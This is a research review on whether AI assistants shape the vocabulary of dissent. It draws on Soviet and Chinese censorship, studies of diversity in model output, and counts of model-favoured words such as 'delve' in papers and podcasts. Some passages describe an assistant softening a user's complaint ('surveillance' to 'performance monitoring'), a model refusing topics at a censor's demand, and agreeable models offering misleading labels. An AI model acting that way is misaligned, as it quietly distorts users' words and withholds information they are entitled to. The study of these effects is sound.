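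Yurchak's account gives some support to Lukes as well. Many young people of his generation avoided politics because they understood it as a choice between supporting the Party and being anti-Soviet. They wanted neither, and made lives that had little to do with either. They may have found politics boring or dangerous, but the official categories seem to have limited what they counted as political. *Everything Was For Ever, Until It Was No More*, a London Review of Books review of Yurchak's book on the period, attributes to him the view that people who repeated the official language also believed it at some level.

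Keeping an inner distance from official language may not protect people much. In *It's impossible for the system not to change* (2022), Meduza suggested to Yurchak that such distance should in theory help people resist propaganda, and asked him why it had not done so in Russia.

Yurchak compared memoirs written after the Soviet collapse with texts from the time, including private diaries, and found that people later remembered themselves as more critical than they had been. He thinks most were not lying, but that the new political language of the late 1980s had changed how they understood their past. Later testimony about private dissent therefore tends to make Scott's view look stronger than it should.

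Lifting censorship did not immediately give everyone new words. *In the State of Post-Soviet Aphasia* (Oushakine, 2000) draws on written interviews and surveys from 178 people aged 15 to 22, collected mostly in 1997 in the Siberian city of Barnaul. Oushakine asked them to describe a Soviet person, a rich "new Russian" and a post-Soviet person, then to say where they belonged. Most chose "post-Soviet" but could define it only as being neither of the others. Oushakine concludes that society had not given them a language for their new position, so they fell back on Soviet forms. He sees the same problem in the national anthem, which had no words because the tune chosen in 1990 had lyrics praising the tsar and nobody had written suitable new ones.

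This is the best evidence here that a vocabulary can be slow to recover. Although the young people lacked a name for what they were, they could still criticise both alternatives, and had plenty to say against them. One called the new rich man a parody of an average American from a cheap film. The missing name may also reflect how fast their country was changing, since nobody could have described it with confidence.

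Alternative language survived in the Soviet period through *samizdat*, the copying of unavailable texts on typewriters, which began as a mass practice with the poems of Anna Akhmatova and Boris Pasternak. Foreign media helped, including Radio Liberty, an American-funded station in Munich that collected *samizdat* documents from 1971 onwards. Dissidents also drew arguments from official documents such as the constitution. An AI assistant could access nearly all of this written material, but it would have less access to speech, such as jokes told in a kitchen. A typist who copies a poem reproduces the poet's words, whereas an AI assistant that summarises or translates it generates many of the words itself.

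### Coded words on the internet

Chinese internet users have invented substitutes for many censored words. They have written "May 35th" for 4 June 1989, when the army crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square. When the government spoke of building a "harmonious society", users began to say that a deleted post had been "harmonised", and then wrote "river crab", which sounds similar in Mandarin. In 2018 women describing sexual harassment used the characters for "rice bunny", pronounced *mi tu*, to get round restrictions on the MeToo hashtag.

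Social media users elsewhere do something similar when they suspect a platform will hide or penalise a post, writing "unalive" for "kill" and "seggs" for "sex". Platforms rarely explain how they rank posts, so some of these users are avoiding rules that don't exist.

In these cases people lost a word and kept the concept, which fits Scott's view. A substitute works only because its users already know what it stands for, so it can preserve a criticism among them but does less for people who have never encountered the concept. In June 2022 a popular Chinese salesman, Li Jiaqi, showed an ice cream resembling a tank on his live broadcast, which then abruptly stopped. Many of his young viewers reportedly didn't know why. Their ignorance is closer to what Lukes describes, although the interruption led some of them to look for the reason.

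Private messages, older relatives and foreign websites help keep the meanings of such codes known. An AI assistant could also help by explaining "May 35th" to a newcomer. But it could instead "correct" the phrase to an ordinary date, or refuse to discuss it if the developer has to obey the censors, as DeepSeek apparently refused to discuss Ai Weiwei.

### Influence without an order or a censor

None of these governments deprived adults in general of the means to dissent. However, the cases come from people who noticed what was happening, and there would have been few such people if a government had completely succeeded. The closest precedent for AI influence is probably the mechanic who said "organised". He used the word because he had heard it constantly, although nobody ordered him to and he would not have been punished for choosing another.

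An AI assistant likewise doesn't order anyone to use its words, and nobody visibly censors the alternatives. It also makes its suggestions to each person separately, whereas Soviet citizens all saw the same slogans, so an audience could recognise AVIA's parody at once. If an assistant changes "surveillance" to "performance monitoring" in Dana's complaint, she sees that change, but she won't know whether it has done the same to forty colleagues unless they compare drafts, which she has no particular reason to suggest.

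The lack of an obvious opponent can weaken resistance in another way. A blocked word shows that somebody objects to it, which can make people curious, as it did some of Li's viewers. A fluent summary that leaves out an event doesn't prompt that curiosity. People may also come to regard suggested wording as their own, whereas Soviet citizens could recognise a Party slogan as the Party's.

But resistance is much easier when nobody punishes it. Dana can delete the assistant's phrase without risking her right to travel, and complain publicly about the software without inventing a code. She can use another model or none. Some writers already avoid words that readers associate with AI, without anyone organising them.

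The lack of punishment should help most when people, unlike Dana's new colleague, already have the concept and notice the change. People would have less of that freedom if an employer or government made them use a particular assistant, and each person would still receive the suggestions privately.

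## Tests of which concepts language models supply

Researchers can check whether an assistant tends to write "performance monitoring" where Dana would write "surveillance" by running the same request many times and counting how often each concept appears. Few have counted concepts. Some count words, and others compare a model's opinions with those of survey respondents. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite an opinion study that found models reflect the views of some demographic and ideological groups more than others. But survey questions already contain the concepts. If a model agrees that employers carry out too much surveillance, we still don't know whether it would have mentioned surveillance without being asked about it.

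### Claims about free speech

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also write that models give only a few generic descriptions of "democracy" and "free speech", so that rarer but reasonable interpretations effectively disappear, which would be direct evidence of ambiguity collapse. They cite *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), which originally had a different title. The current version, at least, measures something else.

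Wright and colleagues took 200 everyday requests, such as "write me an essay about" a topic, and put them to 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. The 155 topics included free speech, nuclear weapons, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. Another model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million separate claims, and a program grouped the claims that implied each other. For each model and topic, the researchers then calculated

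D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of claims that have meaning i. If an answer set contains four equally common claims, D is 4. If one of the four makes up 97% of the total and the others 1% each, D is about 1.2. The score is therefore an effective number of different claims.

The most common claims about free speech and democracy were indeed broad and general. But a claim about a concept doesn't necessarily define it. "Many constitutions protect free speech" and "free speech protects people from the state but not from their employers" each count as one claim, although only the second says what the term covers. General claims at the top of the list also don't rule out rarer interpretations lower down, and the lists are long, with scores in the thousands for the best models.

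The trend is also more encouraging than the summary by Gur-Arieh and co-authors suggests. Diversity rose over time in every model family except Alibaba's Qwen, with the biggest jumps in Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5. But every model scored below a collection of up to 40 web pages from a Google search on the same topic. GPT-5 did best, averaging 2,621 against 3,110 for the search results. A single reader seldom opens 40 pages, so the comparison better reflects what a whole population might read than what one person would.

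Other research suggests that models disagree about some contested terms and converge on others. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe an experiment in which several models applied written principles that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses in training. The models disagreed about what counts as "humanity's benefit" in 85% of scenarios. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite evidence that different models use different implicit definitions of hate speech. But when researchers asked models to be "unbiased", the models consistently ignored differences between groups, which some ideas of fairness require people to consider. This last result comes closest to showing that models settle on one sense of a political term.

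### Names, proofs and love stories

Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, tested ten models on requests that have many good answers. When asked 100 times for a text about a famous physicist, the models named only about 6% of the people on the relevant Wikipedia list and chose Einstein most often. When asked ten times for a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, they gave only Euclid's, though mathematicians know at least 200 proofs.

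A strategy for proving something is closer to a concept than a physicist's name is, so the second result bears more directly on the claim about dissent. Neither result includes a comparison with people. Most people would probably name Einstein too, and many of the physicists on Wikipedia's list are not famous. The models also differed in which answers they gave most often, so somebody who consulted two of them might see more of the possible answers.

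Kirsten and colleagues cite *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which found that models' answers to real users' open-ended requests were similar in meaning. A similarity score can show how alike answers are, but it can't identify which good answers are missing. Checking the answers against a list of valid ones can, and a test of concepts would need such a list.

In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) had Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, write love stories about a nurse. By default, the nurse was a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening words made the nurse male, same-sex relationships became more common. Some stories that opened with a nurse "and his partner" still went on to make the nurse a woman.

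These stories show a stereotype, but their readers would still have the concept of a male nurse. The paper is more useful here for its argument that diversity means little until somebody specifies which differences matter, a choice Rios-Sialer wants the people affected to make. A model could keep varying the nurse's name, city and hobbies without ever writing about a man who loves a man, and it would still get credit for that variety on a general diversity score.

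### Stories about ADHD

*Unheard and Misunderstood* (Zhang, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared Reddit posts by people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) with first-person accounts by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Zhang invented six narrators who differed in age, gender, role and diagnosis, and ran each prompt three times. The topics were relationships, daily life, work or study, and diagnosis.

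The model's accounts usually moved from a problem to an insight and then to a hopeful ending. In one, a 52-year-old narrator called a late diagnosis "bittersweet" and looked forward to managing life better. A 45-year-old Reddit user, by contrast, was angry that a health provider had refused to assess them for ten years. In another of the model's accounts, about work, the narrator struggled to concentrate in meetings, whereas a Reddit user described colleagues who disliked people with ADHD and made complaints without evidence.

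This contrast matters for dissent because the Reddit users accuse somebody, while the narrators in the model's accounts mostly describe their own symptoms. The softening of Dana's letter is similar, since it removes the accusation but not the concepts. However, Zhang chose the Reddit posts partly for their narrative depth, and people who are content may have less reason to post. One student also interpreted the texts, knowing which came from the model. The thesis is best treated as a source of hypotheses for a larger study.

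Zhang looked for accounts in which the narrator had an experience but no words for it, and found none. Zhang's explanation is that models can describe only experiences that people have already named. A simpler explanation is that the exercise was about ADHD from the beginning, so the narrators already had the name. The thesis therefore shows how a model writes about a condition once somebody has named it, but not whether the model would suggest ADHD to a person who described only forgotten appointments and unfinished work.

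### Languages with little text online

Less-resourced languages are those with little digital text for a model to learn from. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) compared the strength of 7,613 languages in daily life with their presence in web pages, Wikipedia and other digital collections. Javanese has much less digital text than its more than 69 million speakers would suggest. Icelandic has a large online presence, with only about 320,000 speakers.

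Khanna and Li classify 27% of languages as "Invisible Giants", strong in daily life and nearly absent online. The label exaggerates, because any language above the median for strength and below the median for digital presence qualifies, even without millions of speakers. The four shares in their summary add up to 102%, so the figures are approximate. More importantly, Khanna and Li measured the supply of text and did not test any model's answers. A model trained on little Javanese text may still explain a Javanese concept in English if enough people have written about it in English.

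Wright and colleagues examined models' answers by matching their claims about eight countries' history and public figures to Wikipedia articles in English and in a local language. The English articles were better represented for five of the countries, and the local ones were not significantly better represented for any. But the prompts were in English, and every local language had one of the twenty most active Wikipedias, so the study did not directly test what speakers of a language with very little online text would get by asking in that language.

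### Why a concept stays out of an answer

Some concepts are rare in training text, and developers can make them rarer by filtering it. Google built a collection of web text called C4 for an early language model and removed every page that contained any word on a list of obscene and sexual terms. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues reported that this had disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. Such a filter could also delete an account of sexual harassment because the victim quoted the harasser. C4 is old, though, and we can't infer from it which pages the developers of current models leave out.

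Post-training can make a model less likely to use concepts it has learned. Zhang suggests that developers discourage anger and despair when they reward answers that raters find helpful, safe and emotionally appropriate, but doesn't test this explanation in the thesis. Rios-Sialer cites several studies in which models had less conceptual or linguistic diversity after post-training than the base models. This fits Karouzos and co-authors' finding that models' answers grew closer in meaning after post-training.

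Sampling settings determine how a program picks words from the model's probabilities. One of them, temperature, changes the probability of word i from pᵢ to

pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T),

where T is the temperature and the sum covers all the candidate words. Suppose that the next term in a complaint will be "monitoring" with a probability of 90%, "surveillance" with 9% or "function creep" with 1%. At a temperature of 0.7, which Zhang used, the chance of "function creep" falls to about 0.2%. At a temperature of 2 it rises to about 7%.

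Another common setting, top-p, limits the model to the most likely words, adding them in order until their probabilities reach a chosen total. With a total of 90%, "monitoring" would be the only term left. Wright and colleagues used that total for all the models they tested, so the setting may explain some of the narrowness they found.

Raising the temperature is a poor remedy because it also makes unsuitable words more likely throughout the text. Kirsten and colleagues found that it did little to widen the range of answers, and Rios-Sialer cites a study in which it increased incoherence more than novelty.

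Asking for alternatives works better. In ten ordinary runs of the same prompt, the models Kirsten and colleagues tested gave an average of 1.9 to 4 different valid names, depending on the model. Every model produced more valid names when the researchers asked for somebody else in follow-up messages, excluded the names already given, or requested several people at once. But when the researchers kept asking for new names, 22% of rounds added no new valid one, and 71% of the names from Qwen 2.5 were invalid. A worker who presses a model for a rarer term might therefore receive one that doesn't mean what the model claims, or that nobody uses.

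Rios-Sialer also cites studies in which elaborate prompts failed to make models more creative. The two findings are compatible, because a model can name another physicist using only what it has already learned, while writing an original story requires more. Function creep is like the physicist because people have already named and described it.

A prompt can therefore do a lot to bring back a concept that post-training or sampling has made unlikely. It can't recover a concept that was missing from the training text, but a user can paste in a definition, or a program can search for documents and add them to the request. Wright and colleagues found that adding web pages this way raised the average diversity score from about 940 to about 1,600. Countries whose search results were more varied tended to gain more. A search that returns only mainstream pages would do little to supply a minority's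 concepts.

### Names for experiences people could only describe

Language models could also spread the concepts that dissenters need. A dictionary is hard to use for someone who doesn't know the word, and a search engine works best with the right keywords, but a model can respond to a long, hesitant description. The user doesn't have to find a sympathetic group first or tell a friend something embarrassing. A model can offer a specialist term it learned from a few thousand pages to someone who would never have read them.

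Having a name for an experience can matter a great deal. Zhang reports that people in online ADHD communities often write "My life finally makes sense!" after years of blaming themselves. In *Surfacing and Applying Meaning*, the study of LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan, a 21-year-old woman recalled being drawn to female classmates in elementary school. She had no words for this until she found lesbian communities online, where strangers in anonymous chat apps first asked which category she belonged to. A model might have given her the words sooner.

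A language model could also spare people the work of explaining themselves. An asexual participant in the same study compared arguing online to giving free lessons to people who did not want them. A model could explain asexuality to anyone willing to ask.

The Taiwanese study tested Queerbot, a chatbot that runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers built it after interviewing ten people and holding design workshops with eight. Before answering, the program searches a collection that includes gender theory, films, websites and articles by local LGBTQ+ writers. Participants suggested some of this material. The program then passes relevant extracts to the model, along with a list of what it has recorded about the user, which the user can inspect and correct. Users can ask Queerbot for support, discuss an issue with it or get help replying to a hostile post.

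Eleven new participants tried Queerbot in five workshops. One described an unpleasant encounter without using the word "misogyny", and the chatbot introduced the word. The participant said this was "like giving me a topic or an issue to explore". Others valued hearing about people with similar experiences when they faced comments such as "who cares about your gender?"

In this example, the model supplied a critical concept that the user had not mentioned. But a 21-year-old student who volunteers for a study of LGBTQ+ experience has probably heard of misogyny, so the chatbot more likely reminded the participant of a known concept than taught a new one. The researchers did not compare Queerbot with Gemini alone, so we can't tell whether the community's collection was responsible. The evidence also comes from what participants said during the workshops, so it doesn't show whether anyone used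 a new concept a month later.

Some participants found labels too narrow and preferred the longer descriptions that Queerbot wrote about them. A model can also supply a name that makes matters worse. The Taiwanese researchers note that models tend to agree with their users. If a woman described her boss's behaviour and added that she was probably oversensitive, an agreeable model might offer her the word "anxiety", which would name her discomfort but direct her attention away from her boss.

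### A test that starts from a description

None of these studies describes an experience to a model without naming it and then counts the terms the model uses in reply. Such a test would fit the claim about dissent better than a general measure of diversity. It could look for "masking", which people with ADHD use for the exhausting work of hiding their difficulties. The description might read: "I spend all day copying how my colleagues behave so that nobody notices I'm different, and when I get home I can't even speak."

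People who know the experience should describe it without using the term. Other people who know the term should then try to identify it from each description, and the researchers should discard any description where most of them fail. Otherwise, a model might fail only because the description was vague.

Researchers would give each description to several models, in new conversations with the settings ordinary users get. They would ask only for advice in one version of the prompt, whether there is a word for the experience in a second, and what people who share it call it in a third. If a model mentioned "masking" only in response to the last two, it would have learned the concept but would not offer it by default. Two people who did not know which model wrote each answer would sort the answers into four groups.

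| Terms in the answer | Example | Likely effect on the person asking |
|---|---|---|
| A minority term | "Masking" | She can look for others who use it |
| A mainstream term | "Burnout" | She may see a problem of workload |
| Several terms | "Masking", "burnout" and "social anxiety" | She can compare them with her experience |
| None | Advice to rest and talk to a friend | She still has no name for it |

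The researchers should also note when an answer explains the idea of masking without using the word, because the person would still get the concept. They should separately count invented terms and terms that don't fit.

For comparison, researchers should give the same descriptions to members of the public and enter them into a search engine, because a model that offers "masking" in a fifth of its answers may still do better than most friends would. It would also help to include terms that are just as rare but criticise nobody, such as those used in bell-ringing. If models readily named the bell-ringing terms but missed equally rare terms for mistreatment at work, rarity could not fully explain the difference, and post-training would be the next thing to examine. Researchers could do this with OLMo 3 by running the descriptions on the copy from each training stage. They should keep some descriptions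 unpublished so that later models can't learn the answers in training.

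## Counts of model-favoured words in human writing and speech

A model that writes "burnout" more readily than "masking" changes a society's language only if people begin to do the same. People's adoption of a model's word choices is the second of the six links, and most of the evidence for it comes from counting words. Researchers mostly count words like "delve" and "crucial", which no protest depends on, but the counts show how quickly people can pick up a model's word choices and how long they keep using them.

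### How researchers identify the words

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, a paper they greatly enlarged in 2026, started with texts that people had written before ChatGPT. They asked OpenAI's models to polish, improve or clarify each one. For every word they then calculated

score = ln(m ÷ (1 − m)) − ln(h ÷ (1 − h)),

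where m is the share of edited texts that contain the word and h is the share of the originals that do. This is a log-odds ratio. If 1% of the originals and 10% of the edited versions contain a word, it scores about 2.4, which means that the odds of finding it are 11 times as high after editing. A word that editing makes neither more nor less common scores 0. "Delve" scored above 4, the highest of all, and "underscore", "boast" and "meticulous" scored above 2.5.

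The scores reflect how three early models edited scientific abstracts, and the same models might favour other words when advising a worker about her boss. Models from other developers also have their own favourites. Juzek had models finish half-written news sentences and ranked the words each one overused. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the similarity between an OpenAI model's ranking and that of Anthropic's Claude Haiku was 0.85, but with Google's Gemini it was only 0.46. In the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, the linguist Karolina Rudnicka gives the example of writing about diabetes, where ChatGPT tended to use "glucose" and Gemini "blood sugar".

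Post-training probably explains much of this. Juzek and Ward compared Llama before and after post-training and found 814 words that the later version used significantly more. The later version also used 813 of these words more than human scientists did in their own endings to the same abstracts, so post-training had moved the model's use of them away from that of scientists.

Models may also carry word preferences from one language to others. Juzek found verbs meaning "emphasise" among the words models overuse in 24 of 34 languages, including Arabic, Finnish and Chinese. He suggests that models pick up such preferences mainly from English text and from ratings of English answers, then apply them to words with similar meanings in other languages. He hasn't tested this explanation, but if it is right, a preference that arose in English could affect people who never read English.

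### Scientific papers

The first large counts came from the abstracts of scientific papers. Researchers calculated the share of abstracts that contained at least one word from a list of markers, then subtracted the share from before ChatGPT. If the share rose from 15% to 30%, they would estimate that models had influenced about 15% of abstracts. Xie and Alanwar cite early estimates of 13.5% for biomedical abstracts from 2024 and 22% for computer science. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) estimates that the share in that field rose from 15.3% in 2024 to 26.9% in 2025.

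These figures estimate how many abstracts were written or edited with a model, but they don't measure how the rest of the vocabulary changed. Besides the hundreds of words that surged or declined after 2022, Bekkerman and colleagues found 71 in their 2.5 million papers that rose and then fell. One was "delve", which was nearly absent before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. Vocabulary changed most in computer science and hardly at all in mathematics, perhaps because formal notation leaves less for a model to rewrite.

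Bekkerman and co-authors found no break in the variety of words, and the density of scientific terms kept rising in all five disciplines. The second finding matters for the claim about dissent because a specialised critical concept is more like a technical term than like "delve". If models were replacing specialised terms with smoother general ones, we would expect scientific terms to become less frequent, and they haven't. But scientists have unusual protection, because a reviewer who knows the field will probably notice if a technical term has disappeared, whereas Dana's manager would not notice that "function creep" was missing.

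Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, studied 638,937 preprints up to April 2026. In the abstracts, the marker words "insight" and "delve" had peaked and declined, but "across" was still becoming more common and words were still getting longer. Sentences became less deeply nested. Hedging (words that express uncertainty) grew less common relative to its earlier trend in artificial intelligence, statistics and quantitative biology, and more common in medicine. The loss of hedging in engineering abstracts is therefore not a general pattern. Hubarava and Ineichen do not attribute any particular change to language models.

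### News, coursework and online answers

Many scientists write in a second language, so they have more reason than most people to ask a model for help. Journalists usually write in a language they know very well. Juzek took the 20 words that a model most overused in each of 34 languages and compared their frequency in news text from 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. The overused words became 15.1% more common on average, while words that the model and people used about equally often became 4.5% less common. The rise was 25.5% in English, 70.8% in German and 88.9% in Romanian.

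Use of the listed words fell in eight languages, including by 33.2% in Persian, 29.9% in Japanese and 22.2% in Korean. Juzek's collection consists of shuffled sentences with no record of their sources. If it drew on different newspapers in later years, word frequencies could have changed without any journalist writing differently. This could explain some of the rises as well as the falls. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* followed up the Korean result and did find a shift in academic writing, so Korean is evidently not immune. The average rise shrinks to 9.9% when the list for each language grows from 20 words to 50, because words further down the list changed less than the few at the top.

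Some of the largest changes are in students' writing. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) found 14 uses of "enhance" in reports written before language models and 122 in those written since. Students also began to write that their results "provide valuable insights".

Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, tracked 56 model-favoured words through 3.8 million answers on 170 websites where volunteers answer one another's questions. Liu chose the words before reading any of the text. By spring 2023, the words were about 14% more common than expected from their earlier trend. To see how often ordinary words drift that far, Liu drew 1,000 other lists of equally common words. The list that rose most was about 7% above its trend. Lists of formal words such as "however" and "appropriate" ended slightly below their trends, so a general turn towards formal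 writing does not seem to explain the rise.

The rise varied widely with how often a site's answers were revised in the first month after posting. On the third of sites where such edits were rarest, use of the 56 words rose by about 29% relative to comparable ordinary words. On the third where edits were most common, it did not rise. The pattern was just as clear among answers that nobody had edited, so it can't be explained by editors removing the model's wording. The difference depended on how often people revised their own answers. Perhaps people who care enough to revise their work are less inclined to let a model write it, but this is a guess, because Liu could not observe who used a model. An average for a whole network or country may hide groups whose vocabulary has not changed.

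### Whose words are on the page

Suppose "crucial" becomes twice as common in a company's reports. Employees might have pasted in paragraphs from a chatbot, accepted its corrections to their own drafts, or read the word so often that they now write it unprompted. The reports would look the same in each case, but only the last is uptake. If employees had merely pasted the word, the increase would disappear when they stopped using the chatbot.

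Juzek told the Reuters Institute that to prove models were the cause, researchers would need either a reliable detector of machine-written text or honest answers from authors about whether they had used a model. Detectors make many mistakes, and authors have a reason to lie when readers disapprove of using models. He and Rudnicka both think models are more likely to be speeding up existing changes in English than changing it by themselves.

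Counts of model-favoured words in writing can show that these words make up a larger share of what people read, but not that anyone has learned them. A reader sees "crucial" whether the writer typed it or pasted it from a model's output, and it may influence what she writes next.

Speech should be a better guide than writing to what people have learned, but not all speech is spontaneous. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 30,000 papers from machine-learning conferences with 1,000 presentations. Words such as "significant" became more common in both. Yakura and colleagues found a similar change in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. But speakers often read from notes, which a chatbot may have written. To rule this out, two groups of researchers turned to unscripted conversations on podcasts.

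### Unscripted conversation

*Model Misalignment and Language Change*, the smaller of the two podcast studies, comes from Florida State University. It compares two sets of episodes from 17 podcasts about science and technology, one mostly from 2019 to 2021 and the other from 2023 to 2025, with 22.1 million words in all. The researchers began with 34 words that had surged in scientific writing, but only 20 of them came up in conversation. Fourteen of these became more common and six became less common, and the weighted average rise was about 23%. Their synonyms rose by about 3%, which could be chance.

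Results for individual words were mixed. Use of "surpass" more than doubled, but only five of the 14 increases were statistically significant, and use of "crucial", a favourite in written text, fell by a quarter. One of the five was "align", which may have risen because podcasters were discussing how to align AI with human values. The researchers took equal numbers of early and late episodes from each podcast to keep the mix of speakers constant. But Lex Fridman's episodes grew so much longer that his show supplied about 21% of the words in the first period and 31% in the second, so some of the change may reflect his guests and subjects.

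Yakura and co-authors worked on a far larger scale, starting with 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes published between 2017 and April 2026. They kept an episode only if at least two people took turns speaking and a program trained on human judgements rated the speech as spontaneous. The program was right about 90% of the time. This left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours of conversation. The researchers transcribed them all with the same software because a change of software can look like a change in speech. In YouTube's transcripts, for example, "um" suddenly became more common around May 2020, probably because YouTube had switched to software that writes down hesitations.

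A word can become more popular for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, so comparing speech before and after ChatGPT's release could mislead. Yakura and colleagues therefore used synthetic control, a method for estimating how common each word would have been if ChatGPT had never appeared. For "delve", they picked 100 words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids and whose popularity had closely followed that of "delve" in the six years before the release. They found the weighted average of these words' frequencies that best matched the past frequency of "delve", then tracked that average after the release in November 2022. If the average implied that "delve" would occur in 1% of episodes, and it occurred in 1.4%, they would estimate that ChatGPT had raised its use by 40%.

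The comparison group excludes the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve". If people were saying "delve" where they used to say "explore", use of "explore" would have fallen, and including it would exaggerate the effect. The method assumes that ChatGPT did not alter the use of the comparison words. That is uncertain, because a chatbot might slightly change how people use every word, but the comparison would still show whether favoured words rose more than neutral ones.

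Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" was about 44% more common in science and technology podcasts than in its synthetic control. To test how easily chance could produce such a gap, the researchers repeated the analysis for each of the 100 comparison words, and none diverged from its own control as strongly as "delve" did.

The pattern extended beyond one word. Of the 36 words with the highest scores, 28 became more common relative to their controls and eight became less common. The evidence was clear for 13 of the rises and two of the falls. At its peak, the typical word in this group was about 50% more common than its control. Words with lower scores rose less, as we would expect if ChatGPT's preferences were responsible. Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released on each of 28 earlier dates, and found no acceleration in the favoured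 words after any of them. This counts against the idea that ChatGPT only reflected a trend that was already spreading.

Together, these tests are strong evidence that ChatGPT changed how some people speak. The speakers were podcast hosts and guests, who speak English in public and often follow technology. Use of "delve" did not rise in sports podcasts. The changes are small in absolute terms. In the Florida recordings, "delve" went from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words. At 150 words a minute, it takes about 111 hours to say a million words, so a listener would hear one or two more "delves" in that time than before.

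### The rise and fall of "delve"

The increase in "delve" did not last. The table shows how far its use in podcasts was above or below the synthetic control, according to Yakura and colleagues.

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months, to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all subjects | +9% | −35% |

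Some of these figures are uncertain. The fall in the general sample, for instance, could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 57%. But use clearly declined after peaking around mid-2024, much as it did in scientific papers.

One explanation is that chatbots stopped adding the word to people's writing. When GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, edited scientific abstracts, the odds of finding "delve" in them rose about 380-fold. The odds rose about 40-fold with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and fell by about 30% with GPT-5. *Beyond Via* (2026) also reports that newer models have stopped using both "delve" and "intricate".

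The other explanation is that people began to avoid "delve", which journalists and social media users were treating as a sign of chatbot writing by 2024. Han (2026), in *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic*, explains such avoidance through enregisterment, a sociolinguistic term for how people come to associate a way of speaking with a particular kind of person. A model's frequent use of a word makes the word more common, and people start to notice it. Once they associate it with machines, it may sound formulaic or fake, and speakers who don't want to sound that way choose other words.

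Alex Mahadevan, who runs a media literacy programme, has always liked em dashes. He told the Reuters Institute that whenever he uses one now, he has to consider whether readers will think AI wrote his work.

Han points out that OpenAI's models changed at about the same time as "delve" became notorious, so the podcast data can't separate the two causes. But if chatbots had merely stopped supplying the word, its use should have returned to roughly where it started. The table shows that it fell well below that level, and fell furthest in the general sample, where it had hardly risen. Some people who had said "delve" all their lives seem to have dropped it. Speakers' avoidance of the word explains this better than a change in supply does, although GPT-5's slight tendency not to use it may have contributed.

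Avoidance shows that people can resist a model's vocabulary without organisation or a leader, but it can also do harm. Yakura and colleagues warn that listeners may come to associate words such as "delve" with low skill or uncritical use of AI. This would be hard on people who learned formal English from a chatbot and don't know which words have a bad reputation. A term of criticism could be discredited in the same way. If models began to put "function creep" into every complaint about software, managers might assume that a chatbot had written any complaint containing the phrase, and ignore the complaint. No study has reported this happening to a critical term.

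Favoured words did not all follow the same course. In podcasts, "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" rose and stayed up, while "underscore", which had one of the highest scores, became less common. On Stack Exchange, "delve" never rose, while "crucial" nearly doubled on the sites where people edited least. Han expects this variety because whether a word spreads depends on what people already say in a given setting and on what they think the word reveals about them. We therefore can't predict that people will adopt a word just because a model favours it.

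### An experiment with mugs and cups

Yakura and colleagues ran an experiment with 496 people because podcasts can't show whether a particular speaker learned a word from a chatbot, from a friend who uses one, or from neither. Each person played a game in which a chatbot described one of six pictures and the player tried to pick it out. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to use one word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup", "fix" and "repair", and "glossy" and "shiny". They randomly assigned which word of each pair a player encountered. After each round the player described the correct picture aloud.

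During the game, players used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and its synonym 17% of the time. They then spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles. After that, with no chatbot present, they described new pictures for an imaginary future player. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of these descriptions and the synonym in 23%. When they had to choose between the two words for a picture, they chose the chatbot's 63% of the time. Only 15 people (3%) mentioned the chatbot's choice of words when asked whether they had noticed anything about its language.

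Because chance determined which words people encountered, the difference came from the chatbot and not from their earlier habits. This is the clearest evidence for the second link, and it shows that people can adopt words without anyone intending or noticing it.

The experiment doesn't show that the effect lasts. The players gave their final descriptions only minutes after the game, each word had appeared four times, and nobody tested them a week later. They also had a practical reason to repeat the chatbot's words, since they were describing pictures for somebody who would play the same game. People match one another's vocabulary too, and Yakura and colleagues say the effect is about as large as those other researchers have found in conversations between humans. A chatbot may be no more persuasive than a colleague, but it talks to hundreds of millions of people. Yakura and colleagues use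 a simulated network to argue that a word from such a source could reach even people who never use the chatbot.

The experiment also doesn't test whether people lose concepts, because it swapped only synonyms. Someone who has just called a drinking vessel a "cup" still knows what a mug is and can describe the picture equally well with either word. But someone who picked up "performance monitoring" from a chatbot in place of "surveillance" might not think to mention that the workers object to being watched.

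A version of the game could test this. The chatbot would describe workplace scenes with one phrase or the other, and players would later explain a new scene in their own words. Researchers would then count how many players mentioned that somebody might object. The results for mugs and cups don't show whether people would resist a loaded phrase more than "mug", because they have opinions about employers, or adopt it just as readily without noticing.

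### Words that did not decline

The third link requires alternatives to the model-favoured words to become rarer. Some have in scientific papers, where the declining words that Bekkerman and colleagues identified include plain ones such as "show" and "bigger". Yakura and colleagues looked for a similar fall in podcasts among the words that ChatGPT tends to remove, but did not find one. In the Florida recordings, 45 of the synonyms became less common and 42 more common, as we would expect if there were no overall trend.

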